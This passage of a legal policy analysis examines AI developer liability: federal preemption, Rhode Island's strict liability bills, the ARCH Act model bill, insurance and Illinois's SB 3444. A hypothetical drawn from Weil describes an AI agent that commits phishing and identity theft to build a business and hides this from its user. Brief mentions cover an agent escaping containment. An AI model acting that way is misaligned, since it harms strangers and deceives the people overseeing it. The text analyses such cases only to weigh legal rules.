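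An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law, and Congress has not passed a frontier model safety statute that the state laws could conflict with. The most likely constitutional argument is that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. Crowell & Moring notes that the three state laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world.

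That argument is weaker than it sounds, because in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. A rule for AI models available in California resembles a rule for pork sold there. An order to halt training in a Texas data centre would be easier to challenge, so AB 1's emergency powers may be more vulnerable to a lawsuit than its reporting duties.

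Federal rules could also replace state ones with the states' consent. California, New York and Illinois each let developers comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. Only Illinois also requires the federal standard to mandate outside audits at least as rigorous as its own. The current federal regime for frontier models is voluntary, so it would not qualify.

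Congress could override these state rules. According to Newsweek, the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would for three years displace state and local laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. If Congress passed it in July 2027, the Illinois audits due in January 2028 could not begin until July 2030. The frameworks, evaluators and computing limits in the other state laws and bills would also be vulnerable, because they all regulate developers of AI models. Duties that apply after a model's release, such as reporting an incident at a customer's company, might survive as rules about use.

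Ordinary injury law looks safer from a federal suspension because it doesn't specifically regulate AI development. A hospital that sues a developer for negligence relies on a rule that applies equally to carmakers and plumbers. If the final federal law still covers only rules aimed at AI development, it could suspend the states' disclosure and inspection duties for three years without blocking the hospital's lawsuit. States that wanted to influence developers during that time would then have a reason to rely on liability.

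How far that goes would depend on the exact wording. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for certain medical devices also blocked ordinary injury lawsuits over them, because damages pressure a manufacturer to change its product. A broadly worded federal AI law could have the same effect unless Congress expressly protected injury claims. A state statute that imposed strict liability only on developers of AI models would be more likely to be blocked than general negligence law. Even though it wouldn't restrict which models developers could train, a court could see it as aimed specifically at how they build them.

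## Rhode Island's strict liability bills, with and without a size threshold

Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed making AI developers pay for some kinds of harm no matter how careful they had been, but neither proposal has become law. Representative Lauren Carson introduced H 5224 in January 2025, and Senator Victoria Gu sponsored a matching Senate bill, S 358. H 5224 covered only very large models and took its size test from California's SB 1047. In February 2026, Carson introduced H 8052, which had no size test.

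The bills rely on lawsuits by injured people. They don't require safety frameworks, audits or incident reports, and they create no regulator. The sponsors were concerned with accidents in which an AI system does something harmful that its user never intended, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). In these cases the user has usually done nothing wrong, and the victim would struggle to prove the developer was negligent.

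### What a victim would have to prove

H 5224, published as Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), makes a developer liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised" if:

- the injured person was not a user of the model
- the model caused the injury through conduct that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate wrong, such as fraud) or a crime if an adult of sound mind did it
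- neither the user nor any intermediary that modified the model intended that conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it

H 5224 excludes defamation and, because of the last condition, most deliberate misuse. If a terrorist gets a model's help with a pathogen, the user intended the harm, so the victims would have to sue the developer under ordinary negligence law. The bill's strict liability therefore doesn't cover one of the main dangers that SB 1047 and SB 53 address.

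H 5224 doesn't define "user", as the trade association TechNet (2025) pointed out. When a hospital gives its patients a chatbot, the user could be the hospital or the patient. An injured patient could sue under the bill only if the hospital was the user.

Many torts and crimes also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires an intent to deceive. H 5224 deals with this through a rebuttable presumption. If a person who acted as the model did in similar circumstances would have had the relevant state of mind, the jury presumes that the model had it too, unless the developer persuades the jury otherwise. The developer can't do so by arguing that AI systems are incapable of mental states.

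In a later letter, TechNet (2026) called this presumption an "unworkable legal fiction". However, Ramakrishnan, who argues against strict liability for AI developers in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, sees little difficulty with the presumption, because an AI agent that pursues ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious.

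The developer has two defences against strict liability. The human-standard defence applies if the developer proves that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. The capabilities-failure defence applies if the model merely performed worse than its user expected, without doing anything that would be wrongful in a human. Both mostly repeat what the victim already has to prove, since a model that met the human standard wasn't negligent. But the human-standard defence also specifies whom to compare the model with, so a model that reads X-rays has to match people who read X-rays, not adults in general.

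### One injury, worked through

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), by a law professor who helped design S 358, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent picks phishing emails and identity theft as the easiest way to do this, and it hides what it has done. Suppose a bookkeeper in Providence loses $30,000, and the model behind the agent is large enough for H 5224 to cover.

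The bookkeeper isn't a user. Stealing an identity is a crime and a tort. A person who wrote those emails would have meant to deceive, so the jury presumes that the model did too. The user wanted a business and could not reasonably have discovered the theft, because the agent hid it. The human-standard defence fails because no competent human marketer steals identities, and the capabilities-failure defence fails because the conduct was wrongful. The developer owes the $30,000 even if it ran every test known to the field.

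The developer's one decent remaining argument would be that stolen money does not qualify as an injury under H 5224. The bill requires an injury that satisfies "the actual harm element" of a negligence claim, and negligence law compensates purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. The bookkeeper could reply that those limits concern whom a defendant has a duty to protect, not whether harm occurred. The sponsors would have done better to state that stolen money counts as actual harm.

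Under current law, the bookkeeper would have to identify a specific precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken and that would have stopped the emails. Weil thinks that may be impossible.

If the user had instead received complaints from victims and kept the agent running, the user could have anticipated the thefts. The user would then probably be liable for negligence, and the developer would not be strictly liable.

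The same condition has an odd effect when a developer uses its own model. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI was both developer and user. If H 5224 had applied, OpenAI would have been strictly liable if it couldn't have anticipated the break-in. Otherwise, Hugging Face would have had to rely on ordinary negligence. OpenAI would therefore have had a reason to argue that it should have seen the attack coming, even though that argument could have hurt it in a negligence claim.

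### Closer to an employer's liability than to a blaster's

Under H 5224, a developer's own care is irrelevant, but its model must have done something wrong for the developer to be liable. This works much like vicarious liability, under which a delivery company pays if its driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, however well it chose and trained the driver, but owes nothing if the driver did everything right and the cyclist swerved into the van. The rule for blasting with explosives is stricter, because the company pays for a neighbour's cracked wall even if nobody made a mistake.

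H 5224 goes further than an employer's liability in two respects. First, an employer is liable only for wrongs connected with the job, while H 5224 has no such limit. Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange, which an ordinary vicarious liability claim would probably not cover. Second, an employer stops being responsible for a worker who leaves, but H 5224 covers copies of an open-weight model that strangers run on their own computers.

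The comparison with humans gets harder when the alleged wrong is carelessness rather than theft. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a diagnostic model that nearly all doctors use. If a court compares the model's error rate with that of competent doctors, it is comparing the model with itself, so the model can never fall short. A general assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down has no obvious human counterpart. TechNet makes a similar complaint about the human-standard defence. Courts could apply the comparison where a human standard is well settled, as it is for driving or bookkeeping, but people also give AI jobs that have no such standard.

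### The size test, and a $5 million gap

H 5224 copies SB 1047's definition of a covered model, including its thresholds of 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million for fine-tunes. The bill gives no agency the power to update these figures.

H 5224 also covers derivatives, including smaller fine-tunes, but sets a maximum cost of $1 million for them, whereas SB 1047's final text set a minimum. This leaves out fine-tunes that cost more than $1 million but use too little computing to be covered models. At $2 per chip-hour, as in the calculation for New York's distillation clause, a $5 million fine-tune uses about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The 3 × 10^25 operations needed for a covered model cost about $42 million, so the gap runs from $1 million to $42 million. If a bank spent $5 million fine-tuning an open-weight model and the resulting model defrauded a stranger, it seems that neither the bank nor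 the original developer would be strictly liable.

A victim could cite another clause, which counts a copy "combined with other software" as a derivative. Nearly every model in commercial use runs inside other software, so the clause might close the gap. But reading it that broadly would make the $1 million limit almost meaningless, and courts usually avoid such readings.

### H 8052: every model and every developer

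The Rhode Island General Assembly's 2026 bill, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, keeps the comparison with human conduct and the presumption about mental states but changes most of the rest.

| Subject | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million, large fine-tunes and derivatives | Any AI system |
| Who pays | Developers of those models | Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model |
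| Who can sue | People who weren't using the model | Anyone injured |
| When the user or an intermediary rules out the claim | They intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | They intended the conduct or caused it by negligence |
| What the defences block | The strict liability claim | Every claim over the injury, including ordinary negligence |

Without a threshold, the bill reaches people whom nobody would call AI companies. Take a student who fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens of text:

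6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^7 = 4.8 × 10^17 operations

Fine-tuning a model for 20 minutes on one H100 costs 67 cents at $2 an hour. A student who did this would be a developer under H 8052. If a flaw in the resulting model injured someone and no user or intermediary was negligent, the student could owe the full damages. The company that trained the original model might also be liable, and the bill has no rule for dividing the damages between them.

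H 8052's wording on user fault is an improvement on H 5224's. A courier firm might know that its driving system very occasionally runs a red light, use it as safely as anyone could, and still injure a cyclist. Under H 5224, the developer isn't strictly liable because the firm could have anticipated the accident, but the firm wasn't negligent either, so the cyclist may get no compensation. H 8052 would make the developer pay. H 5224's wording also fits poorly with disclosure laws, because the more a developer publishes about how its models misbehave, the easier it is to argue that users could have anticipated the harm.

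H 8052's change to the defences could leave some victims worse off than they are today. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a database its developer had supplied. A careful person might have trusted that database, so the model may have met the human standard even though the developer was careless in choosing it. Under current law, the poisoned user can try to prove that the developer was negligent. H 8052 makes the human-standard defence "absolute", even against ordinary negligence claims, so the developer would win.

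It is unclear whom the defences protect, because they refer to a "covered model or covered model derivative" and H 8052 defines neither term. The terms seem to be left over from the 2025 text. A court would probably read them to mean any AI system, so that the defences protect every developer, but read literally, the defences might protect no one. The same terms appear in the definition of fine-tuning, so even the student could dispute whether the bill applies.

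All three bills stopped in committee without a floor vote. On February 11, 2025, the House Judiciary Committee recommended holding H 5224 for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 5224* (2025). FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025) lists the same outcome for the Senate version five weeks later, and BillTrack50's *RI H8052* (2026) lists it for H 8052 on March 26, 2026. Rhode Island committees often hold bills for further study after a first hearing and can take them up again later.

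### Care and activity

The economic argument for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), which separates how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Even a careful driver will hit a pedestrian once in a very large number of miles. Under negligence law, that driver owes nothing for the accident and so has no financial reason to skip a pointless trip. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident and so drives only when the trip is worth the risk to others.

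An AI release involves both choices. Start with care. A developer can spend $8 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $1 billion harm from 2% to 1%:

Expected harm without the precaution: 2% × $1 billion = $20 million

Expected harm with it: 1% × $1 billion = $10 million

The precaution costs $8 million and prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Negligence law encourages the developer to take it, provided the court can tell that a reasonable developer would have. Strict liability does too, because spending $8 million reduces the developer's expected damages from $20 million to $10 million.

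The rules can also lead a developer to different decisions about whether to release the model at all. For example, a release might earn the developer $5 million after the cost of the precaution but still expose strangers to $10 million in expected harm.

| Developer's expected result | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Skips the precaution: damages | $20 million | $20 million |
| Takes the precaution: its cost plus damages | $8 million | $18 million |
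| Releases the model with the precaution: profit after damages | $5 million gain | $5 million loss |

Under negligence, the developer releases the model even though the release costs strangers twice what it earns. Strict liability leads the developer to cancel the release or delay it until the model can be made safer.

These figures leave out legal costs and court errors, as Shavell's model does, and apply to a developer that could pay a $1 billion judgment and is liable for all of the harm. But H 5224 excludes misuse, so if $6 million of the expected harm came from criminals using the model, the developer would face only $4 million in expected liability under the bill and would release the model anyway.

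Shavell's paper is also relevant to who should be able to sue. Customers who understand a product's risks count them as part of its price and buy less of a dangerous product, so negligence can work well between a company and its customers. Strangers have no such influence, which supports H 5224's decision to limit strict liability to injuries to non-users. But customers who underestimate a risk buy too much, and strict liability corrects this by putting the expected cost of injuries into the price. Few people can judge how often an AI agent will do something disastrous, so H 8052's protection of users has economic support too, at least for injuries that money can compensate.

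### Weil's case and the replies to it

In *Testimony of Professor Gabriel Weil Regarding House Bill No. 5224* (2025), Weil applies Shavell's distinction to the courts. After an accident, he told the House committee, courts ask whether an SUV driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. He expected courts to be just as narrow with AI and to check only whether a developer used well-established safety techniques. If making future systems safe will take techniques nobody has invented yet, a developer could use all the existing ones, release a dangerous model and not be liable for the harm it causes.

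He thinks product liability law doesn't fill the gap. It applies only to commercial sellers of products, which may leave out free models and AI that companies provide as a service. Its strictest rule covers manufacturing defects, where one unit differs from the rest, and these are rare in software because every copy is the same. For design flaws, courts weigh the risks against the benefits, much as they do in a negligence case.

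Ramakrishnan, who teaches at Yale Law School, disputes the claim about courts. Judges can treat the decision to release a dangerous product as careless in itself, and Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Society would be much less forgiving of a company that released a model knowing it might steal than it is of a driver who takes the scenic route. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had answered a claim over a model's misbehaviour by arguing that the misbehaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

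This is a good answer where the risk is large and obvious. It is less convincing for the $5 million release, where a jury would have to conclude that a 1% risk of disaster outweighed the benefits of a model whose developer had taken every recognized precaution. Some juries might, but the developer couldn't be sure it would be held responsible, so it would have less reason to hold back the release.

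As the table shows, a developer that pays for every injury still saves money by preventing one, and it even has a reason to take useful precautions that no court would think of requiring. TechNet's most prominent objection, that liability regardless of care "removes the incentive for investment in safety measures", is therefore wrong. TechNet also argues that strict liability belongs to inherently dangerous activities and not to a technology used across the economy. But *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell 2018) argues that courts are wrong to exempt an activity because it is common. Employers' liability, the rule H 5224 most resembles, already covers nearly every trade.

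The trade association has a stronger case against H 8052's definition of a developer. However, in its 2025 letter it called the $100 million threshold arbitrary and likely to become outdated quickly, and in its 2026 letter, after the threshold was removed, it called the bill overbroad. A legislator could reasonably conclude that no threshold would have satisfied it. It proposed defences for reasonable care and for following recognized safety frameworks, which would have turned the bill back into a negligence law.

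The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2025), a group of chambers of commerce and trade associations, argued that whoever controls a step in an AI system's development should be responsible for that step. It said a developer has "little to no visibility or control" over what its customers do with a model. The bills partly account for this, because a customer's negligence rules out the strict liability claim. In the remaining cases, the customer did nothing wrong, and the developer is usually the only party that could have changed how the model behaves.

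The coalition's point does bear on price. In Shavell's account, strictly liable taxi drivers raise their fares to cover accidents, so people take fewer taxis. An AI developer could similarly charge more for risky uses, but only if it knows what those uses are. If it charges a hospital and a menu writer the same, the menu writer pays for the hospital's risks. A developer that gives away an open-weight model can't recover the cost of injuries from users. TechNet's warning that strict liability would discourage open-weight releases is therefore plausible, though Weil might answer that some of those releases do more harm than good.

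The coalition's example of a local business also shows the threshold's effect. In 2025 it praised a start-up by two Brown University students that uses AI for medical billing, but conceded that the company fell below H 5224's threshold. Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026) cited the same start-up in opposing H 8052, without that concession. H 8052 could cover the students if they had trained or fine-tuned a model. The 2026 letter still described the bill as protecting only non-users, which was no longer true.

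Ramakrishnan's strongest objection is that developers can't collect all the benefits of what they make. Change the earlier example so that the release also gives the public $12 million in benefits that the developer can't charge for, such as earlier diagnoses:

$5 million profit + $12 million public benefit − $10 million expected harm = $7 million gain

Society would be better off with the release, but a strictly liable developer would cancel it to avoid losing $5 million. Weil and Shavell would subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target subsidies precisely enough, because developers make thousands of small choices, such as how readily a model answers questions about medicine doses.

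That objection is weaker against H 5224 than against strict liability in general. The developer wouldn't be liable for a reasonable but wrong diagnosis, because a careful doctor could have made the same mistake. Ramakrishnan accepts that a carefully written rule for clear malfunctions would largely avoid the problem, but would rather judges let juries infer negligence from the malfunction itself. The bookkeeper's case could then reach a jury without proof of a specific missed precaution. The developer could still win by showing that it had been careful, an outcome Weil wants to rule out.

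Weil also argues that strict liability avoids a patchwork of state rules, because it has no compliance requirements that could vary from state to state. That is true of paperwork, but the incentive depends heavily on how many states join in. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the US population. If the $10 million of expected harm were spread evenly across the country and only Rhode Islanders could claim, the developer's expected liability would be:

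0.3% × $10 million = $30,000

Rhode Island's law would compensate victims in the state, but it would hardly affect which models companies release unless larger states passed something similar. A release that earns $5 million nationwide, for example, would still go ahead. A disclosure law doesn't have this weakness, because people everywhere can read a safety framework that one state forces a company to publish.

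## The ARCH Act model bill: strict liability for catastrophes only

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make developers liable only for disasters, whether or not the model did anything that would be wrongful in a human. Rhode Island's bills would have made developers liable for harm to even one person if the model behaved wrongfully. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the ARCH Act in July 2026 as a model bill with a blank for the state's name. No state legislature appears to have introduced it as of early December.

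The Act declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, the legal category that includes blasting. It has no exception for misuse, whereas Rhode Island's 2025 bill mostly excluded misuse from liability. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary of the bill, gives a model that helps someone develop a bioweapon as its example of a catastrophe.

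The Act applies if a resident of the state suffers the harm or if the model was available there. Under that wording, victims of an attack in Texas could sue under a Rhode Island version of the Act, which would give one small state much more influence over developers. A court might refuse to apply the Act this way, because the Constitution limits how far one state's law can govern injuries in another.

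### A compute test for the company, a capability test for the model

To be a frontier AI developer under the Act, a developer must have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 operations and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. The Act defines a frontier model without reference to compute, as one that handles at least two kinds of mental work, such as language and planning, and is capable of causing harm on the scale the Act addresses.

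The size test therefore looks at the company's history and not at the model that did the damage. In these examples, each developer built its model without using anyone else's:

| Model that causes the catastrophe | Developer's largest training run | Is the developer liable? |
|---|---|---|
| General model, 2 × 10^26 operations | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Small general model, 10^23 operations | 2 × 10^26 | Yes |
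| General model, 9 × 10^25 operations | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Tool for one narrow task | 2 × 10^26 | Probably not |

The bill covers the small distilled models in the second row, which New York's legislators dropped from the RAISE Act. It doesn't cover the model in the third row, though that model could be just as dangerous as the first two. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes the covered models themselves as trained with more than 10^26 operations. A legislature that followed the summary instead of the bill would leave out the small distilled models.

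A companion model bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, requires either of the same two conditions instead of both. It would therefore cover a company that controls a dangerous model but has never done a large training run.

The ARCH Act also refers to "a training run". A company that passes 10^26 operations only by adding later reinforcement learning to its main run exceeds SB 53's threshold, but under the ARCH Act it could argue that neither run was large enough.

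### The harm floor

The Act applies only if the harm includes at least one of these:

- 100 or more deaths
- substantial injury or illness in 500 or more people
- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, with no minimum figure

If a model killed 99 people, their families would still have to prove negligence or a product defect, as would a company that suffered part of $900 million in damage. A hundredth death would give every family a claim without proof of fault. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly fall below the bill's threshold for strict liability.

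Deaths, injuries and damage can add up over any 12 months, whereas SB 53 counts only a single incident. This takes the Act well beyond what most people would call a catastrophe. Suppose 50 million people a year ask a general assistant for medical advice, and its mistakes kill one in 400,000 of them:

50,000,000 ÷ 400,000 = 125 deaths

The developer would owe compensation for all 125 deaths even if the assistant had saved ten thousand other people. The objection that strict liability discourages useful products is strong here. Counting only single events would remove the problem, but the Act would not cover a chatbot that encouraged 100 suicides over a year.

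### Shared liability and the ban on passing it on

When several companies have worked on the same model, the Act makes every frontier AI developer in the "chain of development" liable, including any that built the base model, substantially fine-tuned it or released the weights. A victim can collect the full amount from any one of these developers, and that developer can then recover the others' shares from them.

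Say company A trains a model, company B fine-tunes it, and the result causes $3 billion in damage. A court attributes 40% to A and 60% to B:

A's share: 40% × $3 billion = $1.2 billion

B's share: 60% × $3 billion = $1.8 billion

If B has only $500 million, A has to pay the other $2.5 billion. If B has never done a training run above 10^26 operations, it isn't a frontier AI developer, so A owes the whole $3 billion under the Act even if B removed the safeguards. Victims could still sue B for negligence.

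The chain also includes the developer of any model that was distilled to make the harmful one. A company might therefore be liable for harm caused by a model that a competitor trained on its chatbot's answers without permission. The company could argue that its contribution was too remote, but under the Act that defense succeeds only if no reasonable jury could disagree.

Deployers, resellers, cloud providers, end users and companies that build products on a model are not liable under the Act unless they are developers in the chain or affiliates of one. Accredited universities are exempt on the same conditions, so a university that trained a frontier model itself would be liable like any other developer.

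According to the Future of Life Institute, developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses that can do little to test the model. The Act voids any clause that requires someone other than a frontier AI developer to indemnify a developer for liability under the Act. It also overrides forced arbitration and liability limits in terms of service.

Read literally, the Act's indemnity ban would void a developer's liability insurance, which the drafters probably didn't intend. In a liability policy, the insurer promises to indemnify the developer and defend it in court, and the Act makes no exception for insurers. A court would probably read the ban more narrowly, but a legislature would do better to add the exception.

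### Five years of liability for open weights

For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer is strictly liable for "all reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm" from any use of the weights or from any model derived from them. If a company publishes weights in March 2027, the clause covers an attack in February 2032 but not one in April 2032.

The special clause for open-weight models is more lenient than the Act's general rule, which has no five-year limit and applies regardless of what was foreseeable. It is unclear whether the general rule also applies to open-weight models. If it did, the five-year limit would have no effect, so a court would probably apply only the special clause.

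Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability doesn't account for the benefits of open releases. They let outsiders do safety research, and a model that is good at finding software flaws may help defenders more than attackers. He also cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's April 2026 prediction that Chinese open-weight models would match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within a year and a half. If Clark is right, American developers would prevent few attacks by keeping their weights private after that. Chinese developers would face the same legal liability, but victims would struggle to collect from them.

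This argument is persuasive when several open models already have a given ability, but weak for the first such model, which makes that ability available to everyone. The Act treats both cases the same way. A rule that held developers liable only for the danger their release added would be fairer, but courts would find it much harder to apply.

### A company can lose only what it owns

A developer with $2 billion in assets that causes $50 billion of harm bears only a small part of the loss:

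$2 billion ÷ $50 billion = 4%

The victims bear the other 96%. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Let x be the cost of care and p(x) the chance of an accident with that much care. Society does best if the developer minimizes:

x + p(x) × harm

But a strictly liable developer that can't pay for all the harm, and cares only about its average result, minimizes:

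x + p(x) × assets

The developer therefore takes too little care and may also go ahead with projects that do society more harm than good. Shavell found that the lack of care is less severe under negligence, because a developer that takes proper care escapes liability completely, while under strict liability care only reduces the chance of having to pay.

Suppose the $50 billion harm has a 1% chance of happening, and a $15 million precaution would halve that chance. The table adds the precaution's cost to the expected losses.

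| Expected cost, in millions | Without the precaution | With it |
|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $500 | $265 |
| To the $2 billion developer under strict liability | $20 | $25 |
| To the $2 billion developer under negligence | $20 | $15 |

The strictly liable developer would skip the precaution, even though it would save society $235 million. A developer liable only for negligence would take the precaution if a court would consider it part of reasonable care.

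*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a reply to Shavell, finds that strict liability produces more care than negligence when care costs money. Shavell's model assumes that care doesn't cost money. This difference hardly matters in this example, because the precaution costs less than 1% of the developer's assets.

Ramakrishnan uses Shavell's result to argue against strict liability for AI catastrophes. He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that good testing offers some protection from ruin. But negligence helps only when the precautions are fairly cheap. In one of his own examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of harm. Basic safety measures cost $10 million and leave a 1% risk, while comprehensive ones cost $200 million and leave a 0.1% risk. Even if the comprehensive measures removed all liability, the developer would spend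 an extra $190 million to save:

1% × $5 billion = $50 million

It wouldn't buy them under either rule, although they would reduce the expected harm by $1.8 billion.

The ARCH Act's floor limits strict liability to the harms that developers are least able to pay for. If property damage is the only harm, strict liability gives a developer with $2 billion in assets the full incentive to prevent the harm only when the damage would be between $1 billion and $2 billion.

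Larger companies can pay for much more. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, about the most that commercial insurers would cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, and smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors just after causing a disaster. But *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at an estimated $16 trillion. A company with $500 billion in assets could pay about 3% of that.

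Trout also doubts that a lack of assets is the industry's main problem, and guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. To Trout, the race for market share and the founders' overconfidence seem more important. If that is right, even a developer that could pay all damages in full might take too little care.

### Insurance and damages for near misses

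The remedies Shavell discusses include compulsory insurance, minimum assets, safety regulation and making parent companies liable. Of these, the ARCH Act includes only a weak version of parent company liability. A parent company is liable only if it manages the developer's AI work from day to day, so a rich parent that left this work to the developer would not be liable.

The Act doesn't require insurance and has no rule on punitive damages. It allows civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap when the harm involves critical infrastructure. But its liability section doesn't prohibit anything, so it is unclear what would count as a violation.

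Compulsory insurance would put more money behind a judgment. With a $20 billion policy, the developer in the first example could pay $22 billion of the $50 billion, or 44%. If the 1% risk is a yearly one, the insurer's expected cost is:

1% × $20 billion = $200 million a year

If the $15 million precaution halved the risk, the premium could fall by about $100 million, so the developer would take the precaution. That depends on whether the insurer can see the precaution. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* that if the insurer can't, insurance can make the developer less careful. Weil expects insurers to check carefully because their own capital is at stake, and to reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run or releases open weights.

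Developers are unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. In a policy for the full $50 billion, 96% of the premium would pay for losses the developer would never bear. Trout (2026) also reports in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that some insurers are starting to exclude AI risks from their policies. Trout, who works for an AI underwriting company, favours a mandate that leads a few major developers to form a specialized insurer for catastrophes, ideally one they own together.

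Weil suggests that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe, every frontier developer should pay a share of the losses beyond what insurers can cover, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. The ARCH Act shares liability only among developers in the same chain. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if the disaster happens.

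Weil's other proposal is punitive damages for near misses. Nobody can collect in full after the worst disasters, so *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes charging developers for that risk when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose an AI agent escapes and does $10 million of damage, and the evidence shows that the same carelessness carried a 0.1% chance of a $50 billion catastrophe. The court would add:

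0.1% × $50 billion = $50 million

Courts would have to estimate that 0.1%, and they currently award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. The method also fails if a catastrophe happens without smaller accidents first. A developer might learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. To discourage this, the proposal would base the damages heavily on how closely the two risks are linked.

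The ARCH Act couldn't use this remedy without changing its floor, which excludes near misses. OpenAI would have owed nothing under the Act for the Hugging Face attack, even though, as Weil points out, the attack involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, the same failures that would lead to the worst scenarios.

### Proving that the model caused the harm

The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when only a few laboratories have the evidence. Even under strict liability, victims have to prove that the model caused the harm. Suppose an attacker used two chatbots, an open-weight model and a university course to learn how to make a pathogen. The survivors would need to show whose model made a difference, and much of the evidence would be in the chatbot developers' records.

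*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that courts sometimes can't determine causation even in controlled medical settings, and that cases about autonomous AI will be harder still without full records of how developers built their models. The ARCH Act requires no records. The institute's product liability bill makes developers keep test results and logs of model behaviour for six years, and lets a court draw conclusions against a developer that can't produce them. That bill also requires the victim to prove a defect, but a state could add the record-keeping clause to the ARCH Act without that requirement.

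Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks. Strict liability eases part of this problem, because a developer owes the same compensation whether or not its tests had revealed the danger. But without a duty to keep logs that connect its model to an attack, a developer still has a financial reason to delete them early.

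## Less liability in return for disclosure or audits: Illinois's SB 3444 and California's SB 813

The ARCH Act would make it easier to sue developers after a catastrophe, whereas Illinois's SB 3444 would have made it much harder if the developer had published certain safety documents. Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and it failed. California's SB 813 began in 2025 with an even broader liability shield, for AI that passed a private inspection, but it became law only after the shield was removed.

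### What SB 3444 would have protected

Under the text of SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a developer would not have been liable for "critical harms" from its frontier model if it met these conditions:

- it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly
- it published a safety protocol, the bill's version of a safety framework, and followed it up to the model's release
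- it published a transparency report at release, summarizing its test results and what it had done about the risks

Critical harm meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in property damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model that acted criminally on its own. New York's June 2025 bill had nearly the same definition and used it to bar risky releases.

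The shield would have removed ordinary negligence claims over these events. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological risk, as its protocol promises, but does so carelessly and misses that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. An attacker then uses the model to kill 200 people. Under current law, the families can recover by proving negligence. Under SB 3444, they would have had to prove at least recklessness, which generally means knowing about a serious risk and ignoring it. That would have been hard to prove against a developer that never found the danger.

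Ordinary law would still have applied to smaller harms. If a developer's carelessness let an AI agent steal $900 million on its own, the developer could have owed $900 million, but if the agent stole $1.1 billion, the developer would have owed nothing. A developer facing the smaller claim would therefore have had a reason to argue that its model did more damage than the victims said.

### A size threshold that works in reverse

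Only developers of frontier models could have used SB 3444's liability shield. The bill would therefore have given developers a reason to be above the size threshold, whereas the other state laws and bills give them a reason to stay below it.

Suppose two companies publish identical safety protocols, and each releases a model that helps someone make the same pathogen. The first company trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the second used 2 × 10^25, at a cost of about $38 million on H100 chips at $2.74 an hour. Only the first company is protected from negligence claims, although it can probably pay far more of the damages.

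A model qualified if its training took more than 10^26 operations or its computing cost more than $100 million, whereas SB 1047 had required both. At $2.74 an hour, $100 million buys about 5.3 × 10^25 operations, so a model could have qualified on cost with roughly half the operations the other test required. The bill didn't specify how to price the computing, so a developer just short of $100 million would have had a reason to choose a high price to qualify.

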